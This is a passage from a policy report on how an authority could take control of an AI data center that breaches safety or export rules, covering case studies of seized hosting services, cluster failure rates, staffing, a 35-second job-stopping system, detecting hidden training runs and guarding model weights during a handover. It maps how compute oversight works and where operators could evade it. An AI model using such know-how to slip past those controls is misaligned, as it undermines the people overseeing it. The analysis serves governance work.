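A sale is the better remedy when the owner is the problem, the business can operate on its own and more than one acceptable buyer can afford it. The buyer brings capital and staff and expects to stay, so it has reason to invest. The authority does not have to pay wages or electricity bills. The buyer also pays the owner, which reduces the risk that the government will owe compensation, though a low price could still lead to a lawsuit.

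A manager is better than a forced sale when the breach is still going on. Newport took almost 16 months to change hands, and Nexperia owned it throughout. Even MineOne's 120 days would be long enough to finish many training runs. An FTC-style monitor could report a forbidden run but could not stop it.

The two remedies work best together. A court could appoint a manager to control access and keep the lawful tenants' work running, and order the sale on the same day. The manager could let bidders inspect the building and its records, which a hostile operator would try to prevent. The manager would leave when the sale closed, which could keep the appointment from dragging on as the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have for 18 years.

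Before ordering a sale, the authority has to be sure that it is removing the right company. If the AI developer at the example site ran the forbidden training, selling the building would only give the developer a new landlord, so it would be simpler to end the developer's lease.

A trustee who can sell at no minimum price can overcome an owner who is holding out for more money, but cannot find a competent buyer where none exists. If no acceptable buyer appears, the authority could extend the deadline, as Trump did for TikTok, or relax its conditions for buyers. It could also buy the site itself, as Britain did with its steelworks, if it had the money. Each of these options rewards an operator that has scared off bidders by being difficult, unless a manager has already taken over.

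A takeover law should therefore specify what happens if the sale fails. One reasonable rule would have the manager serve the lawful tenants until they can move, then close the site and sell the chips to approved buyers. This fallback is less wasteful for a data center than for a dam or a blast furnace, because AI chips can be used in another building. But the chips would end up with several owners, and the authority would have to keep track of all of them.

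## Data centers and hosting services that were seized, failed or lost a tenant

Anyone who takes over a data center has to keep other people's servers running from the first day, which the buyers of MineOne's site and the Newport plant did not have to do. A few computing cases give direct evidence of what this involves. In each, the people running a service faced arrest, ran out of money or fell under sanctions, and somebody else had to decide what to do with the machines. Most of the problems concerned electricity bills, passwords and customers' files, and few were caused by the hardware.

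### Replacing a criminal network's servers

DNSChanger was malicious software that infected an estimated four million computers. It interfered with the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numeric addresses computers use to reach them. Infected computers sent their DNS requests to the criminals' servers, so the criminals could direct users to any site they chose. In November 2011 an FBI investigation led to the arrest of six men in Estonia. The FBI also seized more than 100 of the servers at American data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Feds File for Extension on DNSChanger Trojan Shutdown* (2012).

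The original plan was to shut the servers down quickly. But that might have cut about four million people off from the internet, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Lose Your Internet Connection on the 9th of July?* The FBI instead turned to the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a nonprofit that maintains widely used DNS software. A federal court in New York appointed ISC to "install, monitor, and administer" clean replacement servers, according to Softpedia's *Internet Shutdown Postponed by Court to July 9 2012*.

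The arrangement was due to end in March 2012, but the clean-up took longer than planned. Krebs on Security's *Court* (2012) reported that in late February, 94 of the 500 largest American companies and three of 55 major government bodies still had at least one infected computer or router. A participant in the clean-up wrote on CircleID that hundreds of thousands of victims still depended on ISC's servers, and that it was hard to get people to act even after notifying them. The court extended the arrangement by four months.

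ISC switched off the servers on 9 July 2012, after about eight months. Internet News' *U.S. Internet Providers Continuing to Deliver DNS Changer DNS Services* (2012) reported that several internet providers, including Verizon and AT&T, then redirected their remaining affected customers to keep them online. Many providers had prepared by setting up replacement servers inside their own networks. They could not offer the service on the open internet without a judge's permission.

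This is the closest of the computing cases, in legal form, to a data center takeover. A court put an independent technical body in charge of a service after its operators broke the law, to protect users who had done nothing wrong. The arrangement ended after one extension, probably because the internet providers were ready to help the remaining users. A court could similarly set a date by which a data center's lawful tenants had to move, and use the time before then to find them other hosting.

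ISC's technical task was far easier than the one the manager of the 100-megawatt example site would face. ISC installed its own servers, so it did not need the criminals' passwords, and the service answered simple requests and stored no customer files. The manager could not bring in a substitute set of AI chips and would have to work with the machines and software already there.

### Two hosting companies that ran out of money

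UKCloud hosted computer systems for British government departments, hospitals, police forces and local authorities. In the year to March 2020 it lost £16.5 million on revenue of £38.2 million. On 25 October 2022 a court put the company into liquidation under the Official Receiver, who had also run British Steel after it failed in 2019. The court later appointed two special managers from EY to help him, according to the official notice *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*.

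The Cabinet Office promised to cover the Official Receiver's costs and any legal claims against him. The minister responsible told Parliament that an ordinary liquidation would not have protected public services in this way (Quin 2022, *Notification of Contingent Liabilities*). He also warned that customers might have to pay more.

In their first letters to customers, the special managers promised business as usual. About a week into November, they announced a large price increase, backdated to the first of the month. *Cabinet Office warned of 'serious risk' to services* (Trendall, 2022) cites invoices showing that prices rose about sevenfold, so a company that had paid £50,000 a month now owed more than £350,000. The stated reason was that the law did not allow the liquidator to run the company at a loss. Customers that refused to pay had no guarantee that critical services would continue.

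Leaving UKCloud quickly was difficult. Before it failed, one company that supplied software to the health service had calculated that it should allow three months for a move, but the government expected to fund UKCloud's service for only about six weeks.

The outcome was better than these customers feared. By 22 February 2023, less than four months after the liquidation began, all of them had moved and UKCloud's services had stopped. In *Contingent Liabilities* (2023), Quin reported "no unexpected disruptions to public services". This was the government's assessment of its own work, and it does not rule out disruption that officials had planned for. The Cabinet Office had said that most departments left UKCloud before it failed, which would have reduced the number of customers to move.

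The Cabinet Office provided £20 million on the first day, against an original estimate of up to £40 million. By April 2024 the Official Receiver had repaid £2.5 million, according to a Cabinet Office letter to a committee of the UK Parliament. The final cost was still unknown because the sale of the company's assets was incomplete.

The British IT contractor 2e2, whose customers also included hospitals, failed in early 2013 without such a guarantee. The Register's *Stricken 2e2 threatens data centres* (2013) reported that its administrators, from FTI Consulting, could not sell it as a going concern and dismissed 627 workers. Contract workers at one hospital trust had already stopped work because they doubted they would get their January wages, according to ChannelBiz's *More Staff Given P45s As Troubled 2e2 Is Put Up For Sale* (2013).

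The administrators put in substantial funding to keep services running, but the cash ran out. They then asked customers for £960,000 to run the data centers from 6 to 15 February, or nearly £100,000 a day. The 20 largest customers were to pay £40,000 each and smaller ones £4,000 plus tax. Computer Weekly's *2e2 datacentre administrators hold customers' data to £1m ransom* reported that service might stop immediately for any customer that did not commit to paying by 5pm on 8 February. Digital Health reported that retrieving customers' data could take up to 16 weeks, so customers had days to decide whether to pay for a service they might not be able to leave for months.

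The crisis ended with the sale of the data center business to the telecoms company Daisy, which had taken it over by 15 February. Daisy's chief, Matthew Riley, said that all 150 or so data center staff would stay. According to The Register, a new special-purpose vehicle took over the leases on the servers and network equipment. The administrators had failed to sell 2e2 as a whole, but they found a buyer for the data centers after offering them separately, with their staff and equipment. The manager of an AI data center might also find a buyer faster by separating the site from the rest of the operator's business.

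Many of a data center's costs stay the same when customers leave, so the remaining customers have to pay more. This probably explains the sevenfold increase at UKCloud, and the example site would have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI developer pays 80% of the example site's costs and has to leave because its training run caused the breach. If costs did not fall, the smaller customers would have to pay five times as much to keep the site open. The manager could reduce the bill by switching off the developer's part of the site, but would still have to pay for the building, the staff and any debts secured on the machines.

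### Files that nobody would pay to keep

In January 2012 the United States charged the file-storage service Megaupload and its founder, Kim Dotcom, with copyright infringement and other crimes. Megaupload rented 1,103 servers from Carpathia Hosting, an American company. On 19 January the government seized the servers in Virginia under a search warrant and copied some of the data. Eight days later, prosecutors said that they had finished and that the servers were back under Carpathia's control.

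Carpathia ended Megaupload's contract but did not reuse the servers, because several parties wanted the data on them. Keeping the machines powered and connected cost it more than $9,000 a day, according to Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012). By the time Carpathia asked the court for help on 20 March, it had spent nearly $500,000. At that rate, the total would have exceeded the servers' book value of $1.25 million in less than five months.

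The company then started moving the servers to a cheaper building, at a cost of $65,000 for transport and more than $37,000 a month in rent. It owned the hardware but could not log in to it, and it could only delete the data.

Megaupload wanted the data for its defence and was willing to take the servers. The government said it no longer needed the data but objected to giving Megaupload the servers. The film studios' trade association also objected, and wanted the files preserved for possible lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Carpathia to keep the data so that lawful users could get their files back. EFF said one of these users, Goodwin, had suffered a serious loss to his business.

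Prosecutors had told Carpathia that it was free to delete everything. At a hearing in April, they argued that taxpayers should not pay to keep the files safe, as SiliconANGLE (2012) reported. The judge sympathised with Carpathia but told the parties to negotiate.

They were still deadlocked more than three years later. In August 2015 QTS, a data center company that had bought Carpathia, asked the court for permission to dispose of the servers and their data. QTS's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015) put the cost of storage at about $5,760 a month and pointed out that nobody had used the servers in any litigation since Carpathia's first request.

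At the example site, the owner of the building or the company that leases out the chips could end up in Carpathia's position, with a court wanting the machines preserved as evidence of a forbidden training run while the chips lose value and earn nothing. It would be cheaper to copy the logs and other evidence early, under the court's supervision, and then release the machines for use. The takeover order should specify who pays to store the lawful tenants' files, how those tenants can retrieve them, and when the manager may delete what is left.

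### Records behind another company's login

Amsterdam Trade Bank, which belonged to Russia's Alfa Bank, was still solvent when it went bankrupt in April 2022. The United States had put the bank under sanctions that month. Microsoft then cut off its email accounts, and Amazon, which supplied it with cloud services, gave notice that it planned a similar step, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. The bank could no longer do business, so its directors applied for bankruptcy, and a Dutch court appointed trustees on 22 April.

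Microsoft had ended its service eight days earlier, so the trustees could not get into the bank's digital records. They set up a foundation to separate the bank's activities from the sanctioned group. Microsoft still refused them access, according to the Dutch law firm VBK, so they had to sue.

On 3 May a Dutch court ordered Microsoft to give the trustees access or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank* reported. Two days later, one of the trustees expected an agreement that day and no fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022).

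The trustees won their order within 11 days of their appointment, which is quick for a lawsuit but would be too slow for an AI data center whose control plane ran elsewhere. During those 11 days, the new manager might be unable to stop a training run through the software or remove a former employee's access, and could only cut the power.

CargoLogicAir, a freight airline linked to a Russian company, went into administration in Britain in November 2022. FlightGlobal reported that its administrators found that financial records had disappeared when the airline lost access to its Microsoft accounts. They needed those records to collect money that customers owed the airline.

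In both cases Microsoft was dealing with sanctions and could have broken the law by serving the wrong customer. It had no apparent wish to help the old owners. A similar problem could arise at an AI data center that had violated export controls, because its suppliers might stop serving the site no matter who ran it. The authority should therefore tell suppliers, on or before the day of the takeover, that they may lawfully serve the new manager and must not delete any accounts. If a supplier is in another country, its own government may also have to agree.

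### Landlords, lenders and bankruptcies in AI computing

In the best-documented intervention at an AI computing site, the landlord, DayOne, was under pressure from its lenders and decided to drop its tenant Speedmatrix, a unit of Megaspeed. The decision came after a US order put Megaspeed and its subsidiaries on the Entity List. Companies on the list cannot buy advanced AI chips from American suppliers without a US government licence.

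DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November 2026, immediately after the blacklisting, according to *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today. It told banks that it would formally end its relationship with the Megaspeed unit within 90 days. That is also how long the United States gave data center operators in Malaysia and some other countries to obtain a licence to keep buying advanced American hardware.

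DayOne had strong financial reasons to end its contracts with Megaspeed. In October, seven banks had lent it another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for its Malaysian sites, doubling the total to 30 billion ringgit (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). It also hoped to sell shares in the United States and would have to cut every link with Megaspeed to win over investors. When Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its sites in February, American banks that had lent to Bridge tightened the wording of their loan documents. These details come from a fuller copy of Bloomberg's report, *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, DayOne did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

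If the report is right, pressure from lenders got results within days, without a lawsuit or an appointed manager. A regulator could use this pressure by requiring loan contracts to treat a confirmed safety breach as a default. But this works only on an operator that needs its lenders, and the banks in Malaysia were worried about breaking American law. They might care much less about a safety condition that did not threaten their loans or expose them to penalties.

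Ending a lease also does not give the landlord control of the tenant's computing. Over 90 days, a tenant could finish a forbidden training run or move its chips to another building, where they might be harder to find. When Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026, they found unused racks and no Nvidia GPUs.

Bankruptcy cases so far offer little evidence about AI data centers. As of May 2026, no major company specialising in them had filed for bankruptcy reorganisation in the United States, according to *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*, a post on the anonymous legal site Compute Law Blog. But many of these companies are deep in debt. The post puts the long-term debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, at about $17.5 billion in March 2026.

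Core Scientific, an American company that ran large bitcoin mining sites and hosted machines for other miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, kept operating, and emerged in January 2024. After 13 months of court proceedings, its sites were still valuable enough to attract a new kind of customer, and later that year it agreed to host AI chips for CoreWeave. The comparison is limited because the company's own managers stayed in charge, as American law usually allows in a reorganisation, so nobody had to hand over passwords or persuade the engineers to work for an outsider.

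### Electricity, passwords and customers' files

| Case | Who took control | How long the service lasted afterwards | What happened to customers' files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSChanger | A nonprofit, under a court order | About eight months | The service stored none |
| UKCloud | The Official Receiver, with EY | Less than four months | Customers moved them to other suppliers |
| 2e2 | Administrators from FTI Consulting | Less than a month before the sale | They stayed in the data centers that Daisy took over |
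| Megaupload | The hosting company that owned the servers | It stopped | Still in storage in 2015 |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank | Bankruptcy trustees | It had already stopped | A court ordered Microsoft to open the bank's records |

These five cases are a very small and uneven sample. Three are more than a decade old, and none involved AI chips. All five attracted lawsuits or press coverage, while quiet changes of ownership leave little trace, so the sample probably overrepresents takeovers that went badly. No operator in the table was in business, solvent and actively resisting a manager all at once, as a noncompliant data center operator might be. The cases may therefore make money seem harder to find, and passwords easier to get, than they would be with such an operator.

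The collapse of 2e2 suggests that a manager needs funding before the takeover begins. Its administrators were soon asking customers for money to cover the next ten days, whereas UKCloud's liquidator had £20 million on the first day and could plan for months. Compute Law Blog notes that an American bankruptcy court may require a power supplier to keep serving a bankrupt data center in return for a deposit. A manager who takes over a solvent operator outside bankruptcy could not count on that protection.

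Carpathia owned Megaupload's servers and Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees had legal authority over the bank's records, but neither had the passwords to log in. A takeover order for the example site would therefore have to name the cloud company and any other supplier that controls access. Engineers should test the new manager's accounts before anyone dismisses the old operator's staff.

Customers had the least influence over what happened. UKCloud's customers had to accept a sevenfold price increase or risk losing their service, and Goodwin had to go to court to ask for his own files. A liquidator or administrator works mainly for the creditors, and customers usually rank low among them. A data center takeover is supposed to protect lawful tenants, so the order should give them rights they can enforce against the manager. These could include a minimum period of service, a limit on price increases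 and a fixed time to copy their data.

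## Could an appointed manager run an AI data center?

An outside manager could probably keep an AI data center powered, cooled and secure from the first day, because many companies already do that work. Keeping a large cluster of AI chips productive is harder and usually depends on the old operator's software and some of its engineers. A site owned by a global cloud company may not work for long without that company's support. The best evidence comes from staffing surveys, failure records from training clusters, and public computing projects in which one organisation runs another's machines.

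### What the manager needs on the first day

| | What the manager needs | Who usually holds it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe premises, electricity and cooling | The building's operator and the utility | Machines overheat or shut down, and people may get hurt |
| 2 | The building's control systems, which run the cooling, generators and door locks | The building's operator, sometimes with remote access for equipment makers | An outsider could switch off the cooling |
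| 3 | Administrator accounts and encryption keys | The operator's senior engineers, and tenants for their own data | The manager cannot log in, and the old staff still can |
| 4 | The control plane | The cloud company, often from another site | Nobody on site can assign work or change permissions |
| 5 | Spare parts and vendor support | The operator, under contracts with suppliers | Broken machines stay broken and security flaws stay open |
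| 6 | Staff | The operator and its contractors | Faults take longer to find and repair |
| 7 | A way to stop one job while others continue | The cloud company or the AI developer | The manager must tolerate the breach or cut off everyone |

The list starts with the building because a cooling failure can do damage within minutes. If the breach is a dangerous training run, the last item moves to the top, and the manager might cut power to the developer's machines before looking for a gentler method.

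The third item needs the most care because many of the accounts on a large cluster belong to programs, such as the one that saves backups. A manager who cancelled every account at once could stop the whole site. It would be safer to get the manager's own accounts working and lock out the old staff first, then replace the programs' credentials one group at a time.

An appointed manager would need vendor support right away because AI hardware is so new. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on interruptions in AI training, notes that the machines need frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches and updates to their built-in software. The takeover order should therefore cover the support contracts as well as the passwords.

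### How often large clusters fail

Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that exchange results after each round of calculation, so if one chip fails, the others have to wait. The engineers or their software then replace the faulty machine with a spare and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

With so many parts, failures are frequent even if each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on cluster networking, cites an estimate for 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one fails about every 26 minutes.

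Three published records show what happens in practice when a large cluster trains an AI model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes Meta's log from training Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Meta cluster. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller Korean cluster that trained a model in late 2025.

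| Cluster | Size | Period | Recorded failures | Failures per 1,000 machines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected | About 3.8 |
| Meta, later cluster | About 32,000 GPUs | About 74 days, inferred from the rate | 678 unexpected interruptions | 2.3 |
| Korean cluster | 504 GPUs in 63 machines | 55 days | 17 failures | About 4.9 |

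The Llama 3 rate and the 74 days assume eight GPUs per machine. The three teams also counted failures differently, so small differences between the rates mean little. But the rates are close enough to give a rough idea of how often a manager would face failures. Hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions in both of Meta's records.

At Pilz and Heim's figure of 16,000 GPUs for 20 megawatts, the 100-megawatt example site could hold about 80,000 GPUs of the type they considered, in 10,000 machines. It would hold fewer newer chips, because they use more power. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 machines per day, the site would have about 23 failures a day, or roughly one an hour. Salpekar and colleagues report a higher rate, one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which would mean about 64 a day at the example site.

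Software handles most of these failures. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times during the 54 days of the Llama 3 log. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of three months doing useful work. A manager who took over systems like these in working order might need only a small team to keep them running.

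However, the software often belongs to the operator and may not come with the building. Meta wrote its own tool for finding faulty machines. When its engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right machine 97.8% of the time. Without such tools, recovery is slower. On the Korean cluster, automatic recovery worked in four of 12 cases, while manual recovery worked 12.5% of the time. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours without it. The sample is small, and the manual cases may have been harder.

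The remaining faults need experts. One is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted or invalid numbers to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible for a similar fault.

Some faults take several companies to diagnose. Five organisations ran the Korean cluster together, including the suppliers of its chips and storage. When they first used 60 machines at once, loading the training data took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four machines had shown no problem. The teams had to compare their records to find the cause, and then cut the time to under eight minutes. If an appointed manager had replaced one of those teams the week before, solving the problem might have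 taken much longer.

Experience with particular machines also matters. On the Korean cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job. Some of these machines were slow rather than broken, and the operators noticed this only by comparing sessions. The manager should therefore secure the maintenance records as well as the passwords.

Poor recovery from failures could waste much of the site's capacity. Meta found that restarting a whole training job on 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left eight minutes of useful work, or 44% of the time. Meta raised this to 80% by dividing the job into groups of machines, so that the others could keep working while one restarted. A new manager without the software to do this might keep the chips running but deliver about half as much training.

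Equipment failures would matter most to the tenant with the biggest training job. A customer using a finished model on a few machines would notice little, because failures on other machines would not stop its work. If the authority has already stopped the large forbidden run, the manager's job becomes much easier.

### Whether the engineers would stay

Data center operators struggle to recruit staff even without a takeover. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, more than half of respondents had trouble finding qualified candidates. Dubie, reporting on the survey for Network World, puts the previous year's figure at 46% and adds that 28% had lost employees to competitors. Electrical specialists and junior operations staff were among the hardest to find. Higher pay may not be enough to keep people. In a separate survey, Uptime Institute (2025) found that junior and mid-level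 operations jobs had some of the largest increases in salary spending and also the highest turnover.

These surveys cover data centers in general, so they provide little information about the smaller group of engineers who run AI clusters. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI developer, argues that coercion would drive such people away. A government that replaces a company's board still cannot make a researcher stay or work hard. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and some leading researchers are already rich enough to quit.

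In jhallard's thought experiment, the damage starts before anyone resigns. People stop working late, write more formally to protect themselves and take twice as long over the government's request. Then three or four important people leave within a month, and their colleagues have to reorganise. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors. This is one insider's hypothetical, but it describes a weakness in any order that depends on staff goodwill.

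The argument applies much less to a data center than to a research company. A manager appointed to serve lawful tenants does not have to invent a better model. Electricians, technicians and network engineers do the same work as people at other sites, and their jobs change little under a new owner. jhallard makes a similar distinction, estimating that a government could repurpose an existing data center within weeks if the company receiving it knew how to run it.

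The cluster engineers fall between these groups. They are not researchers, but they know why the storage system fails at full scale and which machines to avoid. A manager could use the site's revenue to offer them bonuses for staying six months, and promise not to punish people who had only followed the old operator's instructions. With a standby contract, the site would not depend on everyone accepting the offer.

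### Could the government do it?

The US government already owns some of the world's largest computers, but contractors run most of them. Contractors manage 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle operates Frontier, a supercomputer with more than 37,000 GPUs. A company set up by the University of Chicago manages Argonne, near Chicago, where the Aurora supercomputer has more than 60,000 GPUs.

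These machines are similar in scale to Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster, so publicly funded organisations can run very large clusters. But the laboratories choose their own machines and plan for them years ahead with the manufacturers. Even then, Aurora did not open fully to researchers until January 2025, about 19 months after its hardware was installed. An appointed manager would have the easier task of inheriting a cluster that already worked, but would have had no say in its design and would have little time to learn it. Scientific users can also accept planned interruptions more readily than a company serving customers all day.

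The government can also change a laboratory's operator without changing the staff. In June 2018 it chose a new contractor, Triad, to run Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Triad took over almost five months later, in November. Most employees stayed and only the top management changed. The outgoing contractor had agreed in advance that its contract would end. A data center licence could similarly require the operator to help a successor and to let employees transfer.

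Hiring federal employees directly would be slower, since an ordinary federal appointment often takes about three months. The main federal pay scale also stops just below $200,000 a year, which may attract a building engineer but not an experienced cluster engineer, who could earn far more at an AI company. A contractor or court-appointed manager could pay market rates, as the receiver of California's prisons did for doctors, and the regulator would not have to inspect its own work. The national laboratories could stand by as managers, but they need their experts to run their own computers, so an authority would have to pay them to keep spare staff.

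### Three kinds of site

| | Rented building where tenants own the machines | Single-purpose AI cluster | Region of a global cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manager takes over | Power, cooling, security and leases | The building, the chips and the local software | The building and machines, but perhaps not the control plane |
| Who else must cooperate | Each tenant | The AI developer and its engineers | The parent company |
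| Can it stop one tenant? | Yes, by disconnecting its machines | Yes, but that may stop nearly all the work | Only through the control plane, if tenants share machines |
| Chance of running well at first | Good | Fair, if enough engineers stay | Poor without the parent's help |

A rented building would be the easiest for an appointed manager to run because the tenants continue to run their own machines. Several companies specialise in this business and could supply a manager. They might be short of people, since Uptime Institute (2025) found that staff shortages and turnover were worse at companies that rent out data centers than at those running their own. The manager would know little about what the tenants were computing.

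A single-purpose cluster has one main user, which makes it simpler to understand but harder to keep running once the breach is stopped. If the developer is using most of the chips to train a forbidden model, stopping that work would leave them idle. To bring in new tenants, the manager would have to remove the developer's data and rebuild much of the software.

The example site combines all three, so a manager appointed to run only the building would have an easy job but could do little about the breach.

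A region of a global cloud is the hardest of the three for a manager to run. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, uses a system run from Virginia to change identities and permissions in its ordinary commercial regions. Each region can check existing permissions locally, so if somebody cut the connection to Virginia, customers' current work could continue for a while. But a manager could not remove a former employee's access in the usual way.

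European governments worried that an American order or a political dispute could interrupt their cloud services, so the large American companies designed "sovereign clouds" with more local control. AWS opened one in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It has its own accounts, billing and identity system, and staff based in the European Union run it. AWS says the cloud can keep working if it loses contact with the rest of the company, and that the European staff can use a copy of the source code in an emergency.

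Microsoft and Google let other companies operate their cloud software. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud services. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers them to German public bodies. Thales, a French defence company, controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software and checks Google's updates before installing them. In China, local companies have operated Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud regions for years.

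These arrangements are good evidence that one company can operate another's cloud. They are weaker evidence that a manager could take one over suddenly, because the parent companies cooperated, trained the local staff and separated the systems beforehand. No sovereign cloud has had to operate through a long, hostile break with its American supplier. After such a break, a cloud might run well for weeks but become less safe as it missed security updates, and its engineers might struggle to repair a serious fault in millions of lines of unfamiliar code.

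A licensing authority could still copy the useful part of the design by requiring a large AI site to have a local control plane, emergency administrator accounts and staff who had practised using them. Once a year, the operator could disconnect the site from its parent company's systems for a day. If customers' work stopped, the authority would learn, before it needed to take over the site, that a takeover was impractical.

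### Stopping one job in 35 seconds

AI developers have started building the kind of shutoff control an appointed manager would want. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage from research to public release. A related OpenAI account, *Control Room*, describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers. The system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene.

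This is strong evidence that a company can stop one job quickly without closing the building. But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to act, and a manager might need days to identify which job broke the rules. The system also covers inference, in which a model produces output, including output that developers use to train and test models. In the first stage of training, a model learns from existing text, so a manager should check that any similar switch can stop that work too.

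The manager would need to keep very few people to operate the stop button. This would take an authorised account, a list of who owned each job, and someone who understood the alerts. Keeping the button working is harder, because engineers have to connect it to each new type of job and repair it when other software changes. If all the engineers left, the button might work on the first day but fail to stop a new type of job a month later.

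Control Room also stops model output if it goes down. That is a sensible safety rule, but after a takeover it could turn a staffing problem into an outage. Even without sabotage, departing engineers might stop the lawful work as well by leaving a fault unrepaired.

A manager without such a system would first have to find the offending job. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they need. Software trained on such records has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their work.

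Even if the software correctly classifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs, it can produce many false alarms. If five of a site's 100 jobs were training runs, it would probably flag all five, along with about five of the other 95. The flags also wouldn't show which training runs the licence allowed. The manager should use them to decide which customers to question, then check those customers' records before stopping any job.

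A cruder way to stop training is to disconnect machines, which a manager with the keys to the building could do without a password. The job on the Korean cluster needed 60 machines at once, and the cluster had 63. Disconnecting any four would have left 59, too few to restart the job until somebody changed its settings. But as developers make training more resistant to accidents, they also make it harder to stop this way. Meta's newer method lets the other groups of machines continue when one group fails, so the manager would have to disconnect a machine in every group and keep the operator from replacing those machines.

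### Guarding the model weights during the handover

A handover gives many people a reason and an opportunity to copy model weights. The old staff may want to keep their work, while the new team may include strangers hired in a hurry. Some of the best-qualified replacements will already work for the AI developer's competitors.

Copying a model's weights out of a data center can take only minutes. One model that Meta trained had two trillion parameters, or weights. If each takes two bytes, the file is four terabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second could send it out in a little over five minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the same transfer would take almost four days. The manager could therefore limit large outgoing transfers from the first minute and approve exceptions for tenants that need them. A limit as tight as 100 megabits per second would disrupt some lawful services,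 so it should apply first to the machines that store weights.

There may also be hundreds of copies of the model on the site. The Korean cluster saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, which accounted for most of the growth of about 510 terabytes in stored data. The manager would need to guard the checkpoints as well as the finished model, since one from the previous week might be almost as valuable.

Encryption can let a manager look after a file without being able to read it. Lawful tenants should keep their own keys where possible, so that the manager controls the machines but not the models. This protection is incomplete, because a chip normally needs the weights in readable form while it runs the model. Newer chips can protect data during use, but only if the tenant set this up correctly before the takeover.

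The authority may need a copy of the weights of the developer that broke the rules as evidence. A court could split the key to that copy between two independent people, so that neither could open it alone, and require a record of every use. The manager who runs the site should not hold either part of the key.

### Whether AI agents could replace missing staff

AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little supervision, could help a small team run an unfamiliar cluster. They could search maintenance records, compare a slow machine with its neighbours and write the software for a repair. jhallard expects automation to reduce the bargaining power of AI companies' staff, first in support and operations, then in software engineering. If that is right, a takeover may become easier to staff.

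Data center operators have been more cautious. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), most respondents would let AI analyse sensor readings and predict when equipment needed maintenance, but not change settings, control equipment or manage staff. A year later, Uptime Institute (2026) still found that operators trusted AI most in lower-risk uses. These answers show what operators will accept, not what the latest agents can do.

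The larger problem is who supplies the agent. A developer that has just lost control of its data center may also make the model its engineers use to run the machines. It could withdraw the model, or the manager might not trust the model's advice about its own maker. Using a competitor's agent would avoid that conflict but could expose the developer's secrets to the competitor. Suppliers sometimes cut off rivals. According to jhallard, xAI staff used Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic stopped them.

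A manager could avoid depending on either company by running an openly available model on the site's own machines. It might be less capable, but nobody could withdraw it remotely, and the site's records would not have to leave the building. The manager could install and test it before the takeover, and at first allow it only to read records and suggest repairs. An agent with permission to change the control plane would need the same checks as a new engineer with an administrator's password.

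## Who bears the losses

An AI data center loses value every month it is under outside control, because its chips age whether or not anyone pays to use them. The owner, lenders, customers and taxpayers can each bear part of the loss. American courts have made the government compensate the owner of a coal mine it seized in wartime, but not the owners of banks it seized under banking law. A licensed data center would fall somewhere between these two cases.

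### Coal mines and banks

In May 1943 President Roosevelt ordered his interior secretary to take possession of coal mines where miners were on strike or might strike. One mine belonged to the Pewee Coal Company, which lost $36,128.96 during the five months of government control and sued for all of it. In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the company was owed compensation, but only $2,241.26, about 6% of the loss. That sum mainly covered wage increases that a government board had recommended.

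Little changed at the mines. The interior secretary made each mining company's president the operating manager for the United States, according to the lower court's opinion in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*. The government put up flags and placards reading "United States Property!" All nine Supreme Court justices considered the seizure a taking. Leaving a data center's managers and engineers in their jobs would therefore not protect the government from a claim.

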